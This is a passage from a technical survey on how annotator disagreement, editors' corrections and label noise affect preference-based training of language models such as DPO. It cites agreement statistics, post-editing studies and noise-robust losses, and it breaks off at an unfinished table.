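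Stiennon and colleagues report figures that can be used to check the formula. Their labelers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time and, on comparisons that several labelers had judged, also agreed with the researchers 72 per cent of the time. By the formula, both groups were right about 83 per cent of the time. A majority of three labelers would then be right 92 per cent of the time and agree with a researcher 78 per cent of the time. The measured agreement between the majority and a researcher was 77 per cent.

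This is informative because a different pattern of mistakes can produce the same kappa. Suppose everyone sees the right answer in the same 47 per cent of pairs and guesses in the rest. Kappa is again 0.47, but a single label is right only 73.5 per cent of the time, and a majority of three does no better. If the Reddit comparisons had followed this pattern, voting would have left agreement with the researchers at 72 per cent.

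Some of those comparisons were still toss-ups. If 22 people each had an 83 per cent chance of being right, they would split 11 to 11 on only about one pair in 3,500, and very few pairs received that many votes. Paying for extra votes on toss-ups wastes money.

### Tastes, shared biases and ties

The formula counts every minority opinion as an error. Suppose 70 per cent of people always prefer a short answer and 30 per cent always prefer a detailed one. Two people picked at random agree 58 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.16 and an implied error rate of 30 per cent, although nobody has made a mistake. A majority vote of three people favors the short answer 78 per cent of the time, so voting mostly hides the minority's preference.

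Asking the same person twice helps to separate lasting differences between people from passing ones. If all disagreement came from independent slips, people would agree with their own earlier answers only as often as with someone else's. In the 2018 translation study, alpha for choices was 0.509 for the same person and 0.239 between people, so people disagreed with themselves 49 per cent as much as chance would predict and with others 76 per cent as much. On that reckoning, people disagree with themselves about two-thirds as much as they disagree with others, and the remaining third of the disagreement between people reflects stable differences in taste, standards or understanding of the task. If the students remembered some of their earlier answers, a third is an overestimate.

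Shared biases, by contrast, make labels look more accurate than they are. If every annotator picks the longer response and the longer one is better only half the time, kappa is 1 and accuracy is 50 per cent. Nobody has shown a bias that strong, but Song and colleagues suspect that length sways people who choose without marking errors. In their side-by-side tasks, agreement was highest on the shortest segments. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. Adding more crowdworkers would not have corrected this. The check against the Reddit data can't detect such errors either, if researchers and labelers made the same ones.

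Ties violate the assumption that one response is right, and researchers often remove them before calculating agreement. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, and Bai and colleagues kept only choices stronger than the weakest option on their scale. Their figures describe the clearer cases, so an error rate calculated from them is too low for a developer who makes annotators choose every time.

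The formula also fails when one answer is much more common than the other. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts labeled nearly everything "correct" and agreed 92.6 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because they would nearly always have agreed by chance. The formula puts each expert's accuracy at 63 per cent, but two people with that accuracy would agree on only 53 per cent of items. It can't be used on word-by-word marks for the same reason, since annotators leave most words unmarked.

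### Annotators who contradict themselves

A more basic objection is that some annotators may have no stable preference to report. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. It then looks for the same behavior in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale, PRISM for model responses and PluriHarms for the harmfulness of prompts.

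In PRISM, when one person rated two near-identical items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PluriHarms had three pairs of prompts with the same meaning in different words, and 29 per cent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. One annotator rated instructions for overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

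Ghafouri and colleagues sort 44 contradictory ratings of identical PRISM items by cause and attribute 57 per cent of them to people with no real preference. This is a share of the contradictions, not of all ratings, since they had already excluded cases where the ratings differed by less than 15 points.

PluriHarms' most important result for majority voting is that the more consistent half of its annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. If unreliable annotators lean toward calling things harmless, their errors don't cancel out, and the formula's assumption of independent mistakes fails. The scale may explain part of the pattern, though, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. PluriHarms also leaves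 open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better models.

These are ratings, many of them on contested subjects, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. It is hard to tell from existing data whether the same instability affects ordinary choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that labels shift with the annotator's state at the time. It notes that preference datasets typically record the prompt, the responses and the winner, but do not reliably identify the annotator. Without annotators' identities and some repeated items, researchers cannot tell whether two differing labels come from one person changing their mind or from two people disagreeing.

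## How editors differ in what they change

Two people can correct the same response differently and both be right. Disagreement between editors is therefore weaker evidence of error than disagreement in pairwise comparison, where one of the two people must be wrong if the comparison has a right answer.

### Mistakes and mere differences

Four things can happen when someone edits the leap-year answer, apart from simply putting right its two mistakes:

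| Outcome | Example | State of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Missed error | Fixes "five" but leaves 1900 as a leap year | Still wrong |
| New error | Changes "400" to "100" | Wrong in a new place |
| Unneeded change | Changes "drifts away from" to "gets out of step with" | As good as before |
| Valid alternative | Writes "but 1900 was not" where another editor writes "and 1900 was not" | Right in both versions |

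Only missed errors and new errors are plainly mistakes, because they leave something false in the text. Whether a change was unneeded depends on the instructions. An editor preparing a text for publication should improve wording that an editor checking facts should leave alone. Two corrections can also differ when both are valid, which shows only when somebody compares them. Unneeded changes and valid alternatives can still mislead training, because a preference pair marks all of the old wording as worse.

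### One sentence, three good corrections

Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten people correct every kind of error in 50 student essays. One of their example sentences is "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today." Among nine of the ten corrected versions, only two are identical. One annotator left the sentence unchanged, and another changed the verb but kept "vital important".

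Three of the versions are all good English, but their diffs differ:

| Corrected wording | Words removed | Words added | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| plays an important role | has, been, playing, a, vital | plays, an | 0.50 |
| plays a vital role | has, been, playing, important | plays | 0.40 |
| plays a vitally important role | has, been, playing, vital | plays, vitally | 0.36 |

All three editors replaced the verb. Two of the diffs mark "vital" as a fault and "important" as correct, and the third does the reverse. The first diff also marks "a" as a fault, but only because "important" needs "an".

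Suppose the change of verb counts as one edit and the change of adjectives as another. Each version then shares one of its two edits with each of the others, so each of these flawless corrections would score 50 per cent with another as the answer key. Bryant and Ng graded people in much the same way, using other annotators' corrections as the key. Their measure, F0.5, combines the share of a person's edits that match the key with the share of the key's edits that the person made, and gives more weight to the first. People could not score above 75 per cent. The missing 25 per cent includes unneeded changes and valid alternatives as well as real mistakes, so it is not an error rate. They conclude that agreement statistics are less informative when a text can have several right answers.

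The number of perfect corrections grows quickly with the length of the response. If a response has five faults and each has three equally good fixes, there are 243 perfect corrections. Two perfect editors who picked among the fixes at random would produce the same text once in 243 attempts on average.

Collecting more corrections doesn't solve this, according to Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*. They found that a few valid corrections are common and a great many are rare, so no affordable number of reference corrections covers them all. They estimated the total by collecting corrections from crowdworkers and statistically inferring how many the sample had missed. Because a valid fix that no annotator wrote counts as a mistake, the tests reward correction programs for leaving errors alone, and programs can match or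 beat people by changing very little. The tests also favor correcting errors with few possible fixes, such as a wrong preposition, over errors in the choice of a noun or verb.

### How many edits are necessary

A person has to read the draft and the correction side by side to separate necessary edits from unnecessary ones. Koponen and Salmi (2017) did this in *Post-editing quality*, a pilot study of five students who corrected English–Finnish machine translations. Most of the students' edits were correct, but 34 per cent were unnecessary. In *This translation is not too bad* (2013), Koponen called post-editing inherently subjective because the same meaning can be expressed in more than one way.

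Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, give a fuller count. They studied French machine translations of abstracts from research on language technology. Sixteen experts in the field and four "translators", a group that could also include linguists, students and teachers, corrected the texts so that a French journal could publish them. The researchers then classified every change in 24 translations that both groups had edited. Grouping their counts by whether the draft was right or wrong gives this picture:

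| | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors in the draft** | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Missed | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| **Changes to correct text** | 132 | 75 |
| Still correct afterwards | 99 (75%) | 49 (65%) |
| Introduced an error | 33 (25%) | 26 (35%) |

Changes to text that was already correct made up 32 per cent of the experts' changes and 25 per cent of the translators', not far from the Finnish figure. Between a quarter and a third of these changes introduced an error. Telling editors to change only what is wrong should therefore prevent some mistakes as well as save time. The ten translators, who changed about twice as many words as they marked, may also have introduced errors by over-editing.

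Missed errors were the most common mistake in both groups. A developer who assumes that every word an editor kept is correct would be wrong about many of them, at least in drafts with as many errors as these, about one every ten words.

### Specialists and translators

The experts in this comparison corrected more errors than the translators and also made more unneeded changes. They changed roughly twice as much text. On output from DeepL, the best of the three translation systems, the experts' TER was 13.8 and the translators' was 7.1. On output from eTranslation, the worst, the figures were 24.4 and 10.6. Minder and colleagues scored each text out of 100, subtracting points for errors. The drafts averaged 62, the translators' corrections 78 and the experts' corrections 87.

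The translators may have edited more lightly because they followed the professional rule of changing only what is necessary, or because they failed to recognize errors in an unfamiliar field. The smaller number of unneeded changes fits the first explanation, and the 131 missed errors support the second. Translators also left more terminology errors (2.6 per text, compared with 1.6 for the experts), while a larger share of the experts' errors concerned meaning, such as omissions.

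The design exaggerates the value of expertise because Minder and colleagues encouraged the experts to edit translations of their own papers. An author knows what an ambiguous sentence was supposed to mean, but even another specialist might not. Authors may also have strong feelings about how their own abstracts should sound, which could explain some of the 99 correct but unneeded changes. There were only four translators, so one careless person can shift the results. A single translator's correction contained all of the group's critical errors.

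Even editors with similar training differ in how much they change. In *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (Vela, Pal and colleagues, 2019), three professional translators worked on the same 100 sentences. For each sentence, they could edit a machine translation, edit a stored translation of a similar sentence, or translate from scratch. One translated 25 sentences from scratch and another only 8. Kappa for the number of edits per sentence was between 0.26 and 0.49. For editing time, kappa was slightly below zero, but it is a poor measure for times because it can count 40 and 41 seconds as a complete disagreement.

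### Writers who edit model prose

Fiction editors have no source text to check their changes against, as translation editors do, so differences of taste should matter more in fiction. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, paid 18 writers with training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction, essays, and travel and food writing generated by three language models. The writers made 8,035 edits and labelled each edit with one of seven reasons, such as cliché or awkward wording. Replacements made up 74 per cent of the edits, deletions 18 per cent and insertions 8 per cent.

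These edits also provide a rare estimate of how long it takes to correct a model's prose. A batch of 25 paragraphs typically took three hours and paid $100, or about seven minutes and $4 for a 205-word paragraph with eight edits. That time includes choosing reasons and giving two quality scores. CH-Wang and colleagues also report seven minutes for simply choosing between two much longer responses.

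Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two 6.0 and 6.3. The passages they selected overlapped with a precision of 0.57, meaning a little over half of the text one writer selected was also selected by another. When the reasons had to match too, precision fell to 0.23. Neither figure is corrected for chance. If one writer selects half of a paragraph, about half of the text another writer selects will fall within that half by chance.

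In one case, all three writers objected to the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and the third called it redundant. One cut the simile and kept only that the numbers stared back, another wrote a new image of numbers racing upward, and the third deleted the passage. Training a model on all three corrections would give it three different replacements for the same phrase. Chakrabarty and colleagues regard this variety as an advantage because it keeps edited prose from becoming uniform. That is reasonable for a collection of texts, but it also makes a single correction weak evidence for any particular replacement.

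Editors also make changes to highly rated paragraphs. After the researchers put the writers' scores on a common scale, paragraphs rated 2 out of 10 received an average of 10.2 edits, while those rated 10 received 2.4.

### Human and machine editors

Who wrote the draft affects what an editor notices. In *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024), linguists corrected translations by people, by a leading system and by an average one. A language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, corrected the same drafts using automatic error feedback. Professional raters then marked errors using MQM and converted them to penalties. The table shows the average penalty per paragraph for English–German, where the leading system was GPT-4.

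| Draft by | Before editing | After human editing | After machine editing | Paragraphs changed by human editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 3.79 | 3.53 | 2.76 | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 3.30 | 2.98 | 3.36 | 68% |
| Average system | 6.45 | 3.83 | 4.02 | 87% |

Human editors changed twice as many of GPT-4's paragraphs as of the human translator's, although GPT-4's had a lower average penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that people overlook familiar kinds of error and notice unfamiliar ones. Another possible reason is that GPT-4's paragraphs had more minor errors for editors to fix (891 against 745), though fewer major ones (211 against 263). The language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, did better on the human drafts and slightly worsened GPT-4's. If that pattern holds, human editors are most useful on the machine-written text that developers want to correct. That model is old, however, and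 a current one might find more of the errors in machine drafts.

As drafts improve, editors evidently still change many of them, but each change achieves less. Human editing reduced the penalty for GPT-4's paragraphs by only about 10 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the average system's. The share of GPT-4's paragraphs without any marked error rose from 33.5 to 45.7 per cent, but the number of major errors fell by only 4.3 per cent, so editors were mostly making minor improvements. Some paragraphs got worse. When a second group of linguists corrected the edited human translations again, the average penalty rose from 3.53 to 3.70, though for Chinese–English it fell slightly, from 1.91 to 1.82.

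### Is a correction preferred by construction?

Berger and colleagues argue that a correction is a more reliable preference than a choice because an editor intends to improve the text before writing the new version. In a comparison, both texts exist before the annotator forms a preference, and the annotator may not have one if the texts are similar. Berger and colleagues contrast their view of corrections with the 2018 finding that choices between translations are less reliable than ratings, although the two were about equally reliable when that study included all its data.

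The argument shows what the editor intended, but other people have to judge whether the editor succeeded. Berger and colleagues tested their approach only with automatic measures. On XCOMET-XL, which predicts translation quality on a 100-point scale, the corrected translations averaged 95.6 for German and 95.3 for Russian, while the originals averaged 92.8 and 93.1. Corrections help on average, but the averages don't show how often a correction is worse than its draft. Automatic scores can also miss much of what editors do. In the study by Minder and colleagues, a related measure rose by less than one point after editing, while the human scores rose by 16 and 26.

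Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this more directly by having twelve of the writers rank three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, a writer's edit and a language model's edit. Three judges ranked each set without knowing which version was which, and none judged a paragraph they had edited. The writer's edit came first in 65 per cent of rankings, and the original came last in 60 per cent. These figures and the average ranks (1.5 for the writer's edit and 2.5 for the original) imply that the judges preferred the writer's edit to the original about 76 to 85 per cent of the time.

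Some of the remaining 15 to 24 per cent must be noise from the judges. In the previous section, a kappa of 0.47 implied that a single choice is right 84 per cent of the time. At that rate, judges would have preferred the edited version only 84 per cent of the time even if every edit had been an improvement. A preference rate of 76 per cent would then mean that at least 88 per cent of the edited paragraphs were better than the originals. A correction used as a preference would therefore be wrong at most 12 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a plain choice. This estimate is rough because it takes the judges' accuracy from another task. The conditions were also favorable, since the drafts had obvious weaknesses and the judges shared the editors' training and ideas about good prose.

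In the same rankings, the language model's edits had an average rank of 1.99 both when a writer had selected the passages to rewrite and when the model chose them itself. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in rewriting rather than in finding the faults. Each method was used on a different half of the paragraphs, so a small benefit from human selection could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

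A correction as a whole is more reliable than the individual edits in it. By Minder and colleagues' counts, 61 per cent of the experts' changes and 64 per cent of the translators' turned an error into correct text. Another 24 and 16 per cent, respectively, replaced one correct wording with another, and the remaining 15 and 20 per cent left or created an error. The corrected abstracts were still much better than the drafts. A developer who splits each correction into one preference pair per edit would therefore get many pairs in which neither version is really better, and some in which the worse version is marked as preferred.

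### Segments that editors leave alone

An unchanged segment produces no preference pair. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, editors left 5,263 of 9,290 Russian segments unchanged (56.7 per cent) and 448 of 7,000 German ones (6.4 per cent), which left 4,027 Russian pairs and 6,552 German ones. A developer would therefore have to pay for the review of 2.3 segments per Russian pair and 1.07 per German pair.

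The Russian texts came from software documentation translated by Microsoft's own production system, while the German texts came from Wikipedia and a different system, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the German editors were fussier. When an editor rightly leaves a good draft alone, there is no pair to compare. Berger and colleagues kept the unchanged segments as examples to imitate, since an editor had at least accepted them. That acceptance is uncertain evidence of quality, because the translators missed 37 per cent of errors.

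The share of unchanged texts also depends on their length. If editors left each sentence unchanged 56.7 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would leave a ten-sentence response unchanged only 0.3 per cent of the time. Editing long chat responses would therefore nearly always produce a pair, although the two versions might differ by only one minor edit.

### Edits of an older system's output

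An edited text also keeps much of its draft. Liu and colleagues found that translations based on the same draft stayed similar even after different editors had revised them. This creates a problem when a developer replaces the model that wrote the draft, because the editor's text improves on a draft that the new model might never write.

*StalePO* examines this problem at Amazon, where editors had corrected translations by earlier systems and the company wanted to use the corrections to train a newer one, based on the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS. The English–Hindi corrections were closer on average to the old systems' output (mean TER 0.426) than to the new model's (0.517). Of the corrected segments, 55.3 per cent were closer to the old output, 23.7 per cent were closer to the new, and the rest were equally close to both. Some of the gap might have existed even if the editors had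 never seen a draft, since the newer model may translate more freely. The corrections are also not a typical sample, because the researchers selected them for making the style more conversational or tidying the punctuation.

Such a correction can be better than the old draft and still worse than the new model's own translation in most respects, while being better in a few, such as following the company's style guide. DPO widens the gap between the corrected and original texts but doesn't control how it does so. It may make an inferior correction more probable. The modified loss tries to learn from the difference without imitating either text. With $r(y)$ as in the DPO loss, it is

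$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma\big(\tilde r(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\tilde r(y_w) - \tilde r(y_l)\big) + \lambda \max\big(0,\, -r(y_b)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the correction, $y_l$ the old draft and $y_b$ the new model's own translation from before training. The adjusted reward is $\tilde r(y) = \beta\,(r(y) + \alpha D(y))$. The term $D(y)$ adds up how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved at each position, so that changes in opposite directions can't cancel out over the whole sentence.

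At the start of training, the first two terms lower the probability of only the old draft, because their effects on the correction cancel exactly. As the gap between the two texts widens, the second term weakens and the first begins to lower the probability of the correction too. The last term is an anchor that acts only if the new model's own translation becomes less probable than it was before training.

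The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to run seven quality checks on each segment, and measured the percentage of segments that passed all seven. The table shows the change in this percentage from the untrained model for English–Hindi.

| Training method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| Downward push only | +0.6 |
| DPO with anchor | −0.2 |
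| DPO with per-token term | +0.5 |
| Downward push and anchor | +7.4 |
| All three parts (StalePO) | +14.9 |

For English–Turkish, where the researchers used every correction, DPO lowered the pass rate by 0.2 points and StalePO raised it by 4.6. Professional translators checked 2,000 Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points, close to the automatic result. The improvement came mainly from style and fluency, while accuracy fell by 5.4 points on the automatic check and 3.5 on the human one. Amazon doesn't disclose the starting pass rates, so the relative size of the gains is unknown. Each method had only one training run.

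Old corrections can still be useful, but the experiment doesn't show that their age is why DPO failed. Showing that would require comparing them with fresh corrections of the new model's output, which the researchers did not collect. DPO made the model's translations slightly more like the old corrections, raising BLEU from 37.4 to 39.1, but did not improve the pass rate. Imitating the corrections raised BLEU to 45.8, while StalePO lowered it to 36.4. A developer who judged the methods by BLEU against the old corrections would therefore have chosen the wrong one. In one example, the StalePO model wrote the English word "enter" in Hindi script, as the style guide required, and lost points because the editor had used a formal Hindi word.

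According to the paper, the method can't improve a model that already beats the corrections in every respect, and imitation works better when the corrections are better in every respect. A developer therefore needs to compare old corrections with the current model's output before choosing how to train on them, and this comparison requires some new human judgments.

*StalePO* describes collecting fresh corrections for every new model as prohibitively expensive for a service that translates millions of segments a month. Replacing only the training set would cost far less. The Hindi set has about 24,000 segments, and the segments in the human check averaged 12 words. At that length and the Czech editors' 5.66 seconds per word, correcting the whole set would take about 465 hours, or $8,400 at the $18 an hour assumed earlier. If only one correction in ten were of the right kind, the cost would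 be ten times as high.

Translation companies often get corrections as a by-product, because they have to edit the text before publishing it anyway. Developers of chat assistants usually have no other use for a corrected response, so they would have to pay the full cost of each set of corrections, and pay for a new set whenever a new model had improved too much for the old corrections to be useful.

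## What a noisy label is worth in training

Whether new edits are worth paying for depends on how much a model learns from each one compared with the pairwise choices annotators could make in the same time. Annotators make mistakes in both tasks, but a wrong edit affects training differently from a wrong choice.

### Bits in a choice and in a set of marks

Information theory measures a label by how much uncertainty it removes. If two responses are equally likely to be the better one, a choice that is always right removes one bit. A choice that is right with probability $a$ carries only

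$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits. At 84 per cent accuracy, the rate implied by a kappa of 0.47, that is 0.37 bits.

An annotator can supply far more information by marking the wrong words in a response than by choosing between two responses. The image descriptions in the data that Yu and colleagues collected averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. If three of 64 words are wrong, there are 41,664 possible sets of three, so an annotator who correctly marks all three supplies $\log_2 41{,}664$, or 15.3 bits, which is 42 times as much as the choice supplies.

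The figure falls quickly when annotators make mistakes. If only two of the three marked words are wrong, the marks carry 7.8 bits, and if only one is, 2.9. The calculation also treats every word as equally likely to be wrong. If a model has already narrowed the errors down to ten words, such as the numbers and names, finding out which three are wrong adds at most 6.9 bits. A correction also supplies the replacement words, but if a fault has three equally good fixes, 1.6 bits of the correction record only which one the editor chose.

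The factor of 42 is an upper limit on how much more the marks can reveal about the text. The difference in what a model learns has to be measured in experiments, for two reasons. First, even 15 perfectly reliable bits describe only one text. Knowing that "five" is wrong in one answer about leap years helps a model only if it would make the same or a related mistake elsewhere. Second, the one bit in a choice has more effect than its size suggests. In DPO, the two responses determine which words' probabilities training adjusts, and the choice determines only which response to make more likely and which less likely.

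*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) kept the prompts and responses fixed and changed only the detail of the labels. GPT-4o scored every sentence on five qualities, such as correctness and clarity, so a ten-sentence response received 50 scores. Training weighted the sentences by these scores. On Arena-Hard, a test of demanding user requests with a language model as judge, the win rate of Qwen2-7B rose from 29.4 per cent with plain DPO to 30.3 per cent with 2D-DPO. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 25.9 to 27.0 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals extend about two points either way, so both gains could be due to chance. Human scores might be worth more than GPT-4o's, but a large increase in labeling doesn't guarantee a large gain.

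### A wrong choice reverses the pair

One of the two leap-year answers has 60 words and two mistakes, and the other has 24 words and no mistakes. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO starts by pushing every word with a strength of 0.05. If the annotator prefers the short answer, training makes its 24 words more probable and the other 60 less probable. If the annotator overlooks the mistakes and prefers the long answer, every push changes direction, so training makes "five" and "one too" more probable and "four" less probable. It also changes the probabilities of 80 words that have nothing to do with either mistake.

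If 16 per cent of labels are wrong, the average push in the right direction is 0.84 × 0.05 − 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.034, which is 68 per cent of the 0.05 it would be if every label were correct. In general, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ leaves a fraction $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of the push.

Wrong labels have more influence later in training, because DPO gives a pair more weight when the model assigns its label a lower probability. Suppose 16 per cent of labels are wrong and the model has learned to favor the better response with a probability of 0.95. A correctly labeled pair then has a weight of 0.05 and a mislabeled one has a weight of 0.95. Mislabeled pairs push the model in the opposite direction, so the average push is 0.84 × 0.05 − 0.16 × 0.95 = −0.11, and training lowers the probability until it reaches 0.84. The model still ranks the two responses correctly, so random errors do limited damage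 when there are enough pairs to average over. They do more damage if the model memorizes individual pairs, including the mislabeled ones.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss to remove this pull. If $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss for a pair as labeled and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ the loss with the label reversed, the corrected loss is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

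This adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of every pair. In the example, that is 0.235, and the average weight becomes 0.84 × 0.285 − 0.16 × 1.185 = 0.05, the same as with clean labels. But each mislabeled pair now moves the model further in the wrong direction, so single updates are noisier and training needs more pairs to average out the noise.

For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee for the corrected loss requires about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels. Under the assumptions used to convert kappa into an error rate in the section on agreement, $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ equals kappa. Replacing one clean choice therefore takes about 2.1 noisy choices at a kappa of 0.47, and five at a kappa of 0.20.

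They tested the loss by training GPT-2 Large, a small and now very old model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier to supply the true preferences, dropped near-ties, and then reversed 40 per cent of the labels. On these noisy labels, plain DPO reached an average reward of 0.88 and the corrected loss reached 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean labels. A more cautious alternative, which lowers the weights instead of raising them, reached 0.83.

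By the formula, 25 noisy pairs are worth one clean pair at 40 per cent noise, so the 10,000 training pairs were worth about 400. Training on them still matched the result for clean labels, which suggests that the task was easy. The corrected loss had a smaller advantage over plain DPO on a dataset of real conversations, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1. It improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51.2 per cent over its starting point, compared with 45.8 per cent for plain DPO.

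Methods that protect against label noise can hurt performance when the labels are clean. In one test in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), plain DPO scored 55.0 on clean labels, while two noise-resistant variants scored 40.0 and 35.3. With low noise, DPO fell to 45.0 and the variants rose to 54.8 and 63.9. A developer therefore needs a rough idea of the error rate before choosing a loss.

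### Unneeded edits and missed errors

Suppose an editor fixes both mistakes in the leap-year answer but also changes "drifts away from" to "gets out of step with". If training gives changed words a weight of 1 and all others 0, 13 words now have weight instead of five, and eight of the 13 are a matter of taste. Yu and colleagues instead weight changed words five times as much as the rest. Under their scheme, the two necessary insertions drop from 15 to 11 per cent of the weight in the corrected text, while the five unnecessary insertions get 28 per cent.

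This wastes part of the update but doesn't teach the model anything false. If other editors prefer "drifts away from", the opposing updates will roughly cancel over many corrections, but if all the editors share a preference, the model will learn it.

The effect of a missed error depends on how training treats unmarked words. One version of the translation experiment with ten annotators gave marked words a weight of −0.5 and all others +0.5, so a missed error counted as a good word. The translators who corrected French abstracts missed 37 per cent of the errors. If people who mark errors missed as many, the average weight on a wrong word would be 0.63 × (−0.5) + 0.37 × 0.5 = −0.13, about a quarter of the intended −0.5. If they missed more than half, training would reinforce errors on average. With weights of 1 for unmarked words and 0 for marked ones, training would reinforce missed errors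 at full strength and never discourage the marked ones. Weights taken from the diff of a correction are safer because unchanged words get a weight of 0, so training neither reinforces nor discourages a missed error.

The French abstracts also allow a rough comparison between edits and choices. Of the experts' changes, 61 per cent fixed an error and 8 per cent introduced one. If the other changes cancel out, an edit gives on average 53 per cent of the training signal of a noise-free label, compared with 68 per cent for a choice that is 84 per cent accurate. On these figures, a single edit is no more reliable than a single choice, although one correction usually contains several edits.

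Recent methods try to reduce the effect of noise word by word, without asking annotators for more detail. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, derive a weight for position $t$ in a pair,

$$w_t \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\lVert \nabla \delta_t \rVert\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that the label is wrong, $\lVert \nabla \delta_t \rVert$ measures how strongly that position would change the model, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious training should be. Positions that could do the most damage get the least weight.

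Nobody knows $\eta$ for a given pair, and finding the gradient for each position takes a lot of computation, so in practice Zhu and colleagues use a substitute. They rank all tokens in a training batch by probability and compare the rank of each token in the preferred response with the rank of the token at the same position in the rejected one. This pairing is arbitrary when the responses are worded differently. If each word were one token, "four" in the short answer of the leap-year pair would be compared with "calendar" in the long one, because both are the twelfth word. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report better results on two standard datasets than methods that weight whole pairs.

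Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, add a penalty on tokens in the rejected response that training has made unusually probable. They report that performance drops by only 2.9 per cent when 20 per cent of the pairs are reversed. It is not obvious why the penalty should help with reversed pairs, since the rejected response is then the better one and the penalty may fall on its good words.

Both groups reversed whole pairs. No study seems to have corrupted human marks at a known rate and measured the effect on training. The closest test is the random control in the translation experiment, where marks placed at random still produced about two-fifths of the improvement in TER.

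### 1,400 corrections against thousands of rankings

The best-known evidence that corrections are efficient comes from Yu and colleagues. To stop a model called Muffin from describing things that were not in the picture, they had annotators correct its responses to 1,400 prompts. About 41 per cent of the corrected segments concerned objects, 20 per cent positions and 17 per cent numbers.

Muffin made up details about as rarely after training on 200 corrections as it did after training on 2,200 human rankings from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. Yu and colleagues explain this by dividing the difference between two responses into three parts: what people really prefer, superficial habits that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. Two separately written responses differ in all three. A correction keeps most of the wording, so more of the remaining difference reflects what people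 really prefer.

That is a good reason to expect an advantage, but the tenfold figure probably overstates it. The corrections were made to Muffin's own responses, while the rankings presumably compared responses from the other project's model. Part of the advantage may come from training on the model's own mistakes, which a developer can also do with comparisons of the model's own responses.

The corrections also account for only part of the final result, as the share of responses containing a made-up detail shows:

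| Version of the model | Responses with a made-up detail |
|---|---|
| Muffin before training | 74.7% |
| After training on ordinary visual questions | 65.1% |
| With corrections as well, plain DPO | 57.5% |
| With corrections and extra weight on changed words | 55.5% |

Half of the improvement came from training on ordinary questions and answers about images, without any corrections. Using the corrections as plain preference pairs added another 7.6 points. Giving extra weight to the changed words added 2 points, but that is only about three responses on a test of 146 items.

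Text from a stronger model is not necessarily a better label. When the researchers trained the model on 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, a much stronger model, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and 75.3 per cent of its responses contained something made up. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to give more detail than it could see.

### Revisions need a suitable loss

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, compared revisions with choices more systematically, though without human annotators. They built four sets of preference pairs from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. In one set, GPT-4-turbo revised the model's response. In another, GPT-4-turbo chose between two of the model's own responses. A third reused existing choices between other models' responses from UltraFeedback,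 a public preference dataset. In the fourth, GPT-4-turbo wrote a response from scratch, which the researchers treated as the preferred one.

They also proposed losses that control whether each response becomes more or less probable, which DPO leaves open. With $r(y)$ as in the DPO loss, the one called APO-zero is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_l)\big).$$

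It raises the probability of the preferred response and separately lowers that of the rejected one. The table shows the best gain, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Preference pairs | June, DPO | June, APO-zero | August, DPO | August, APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
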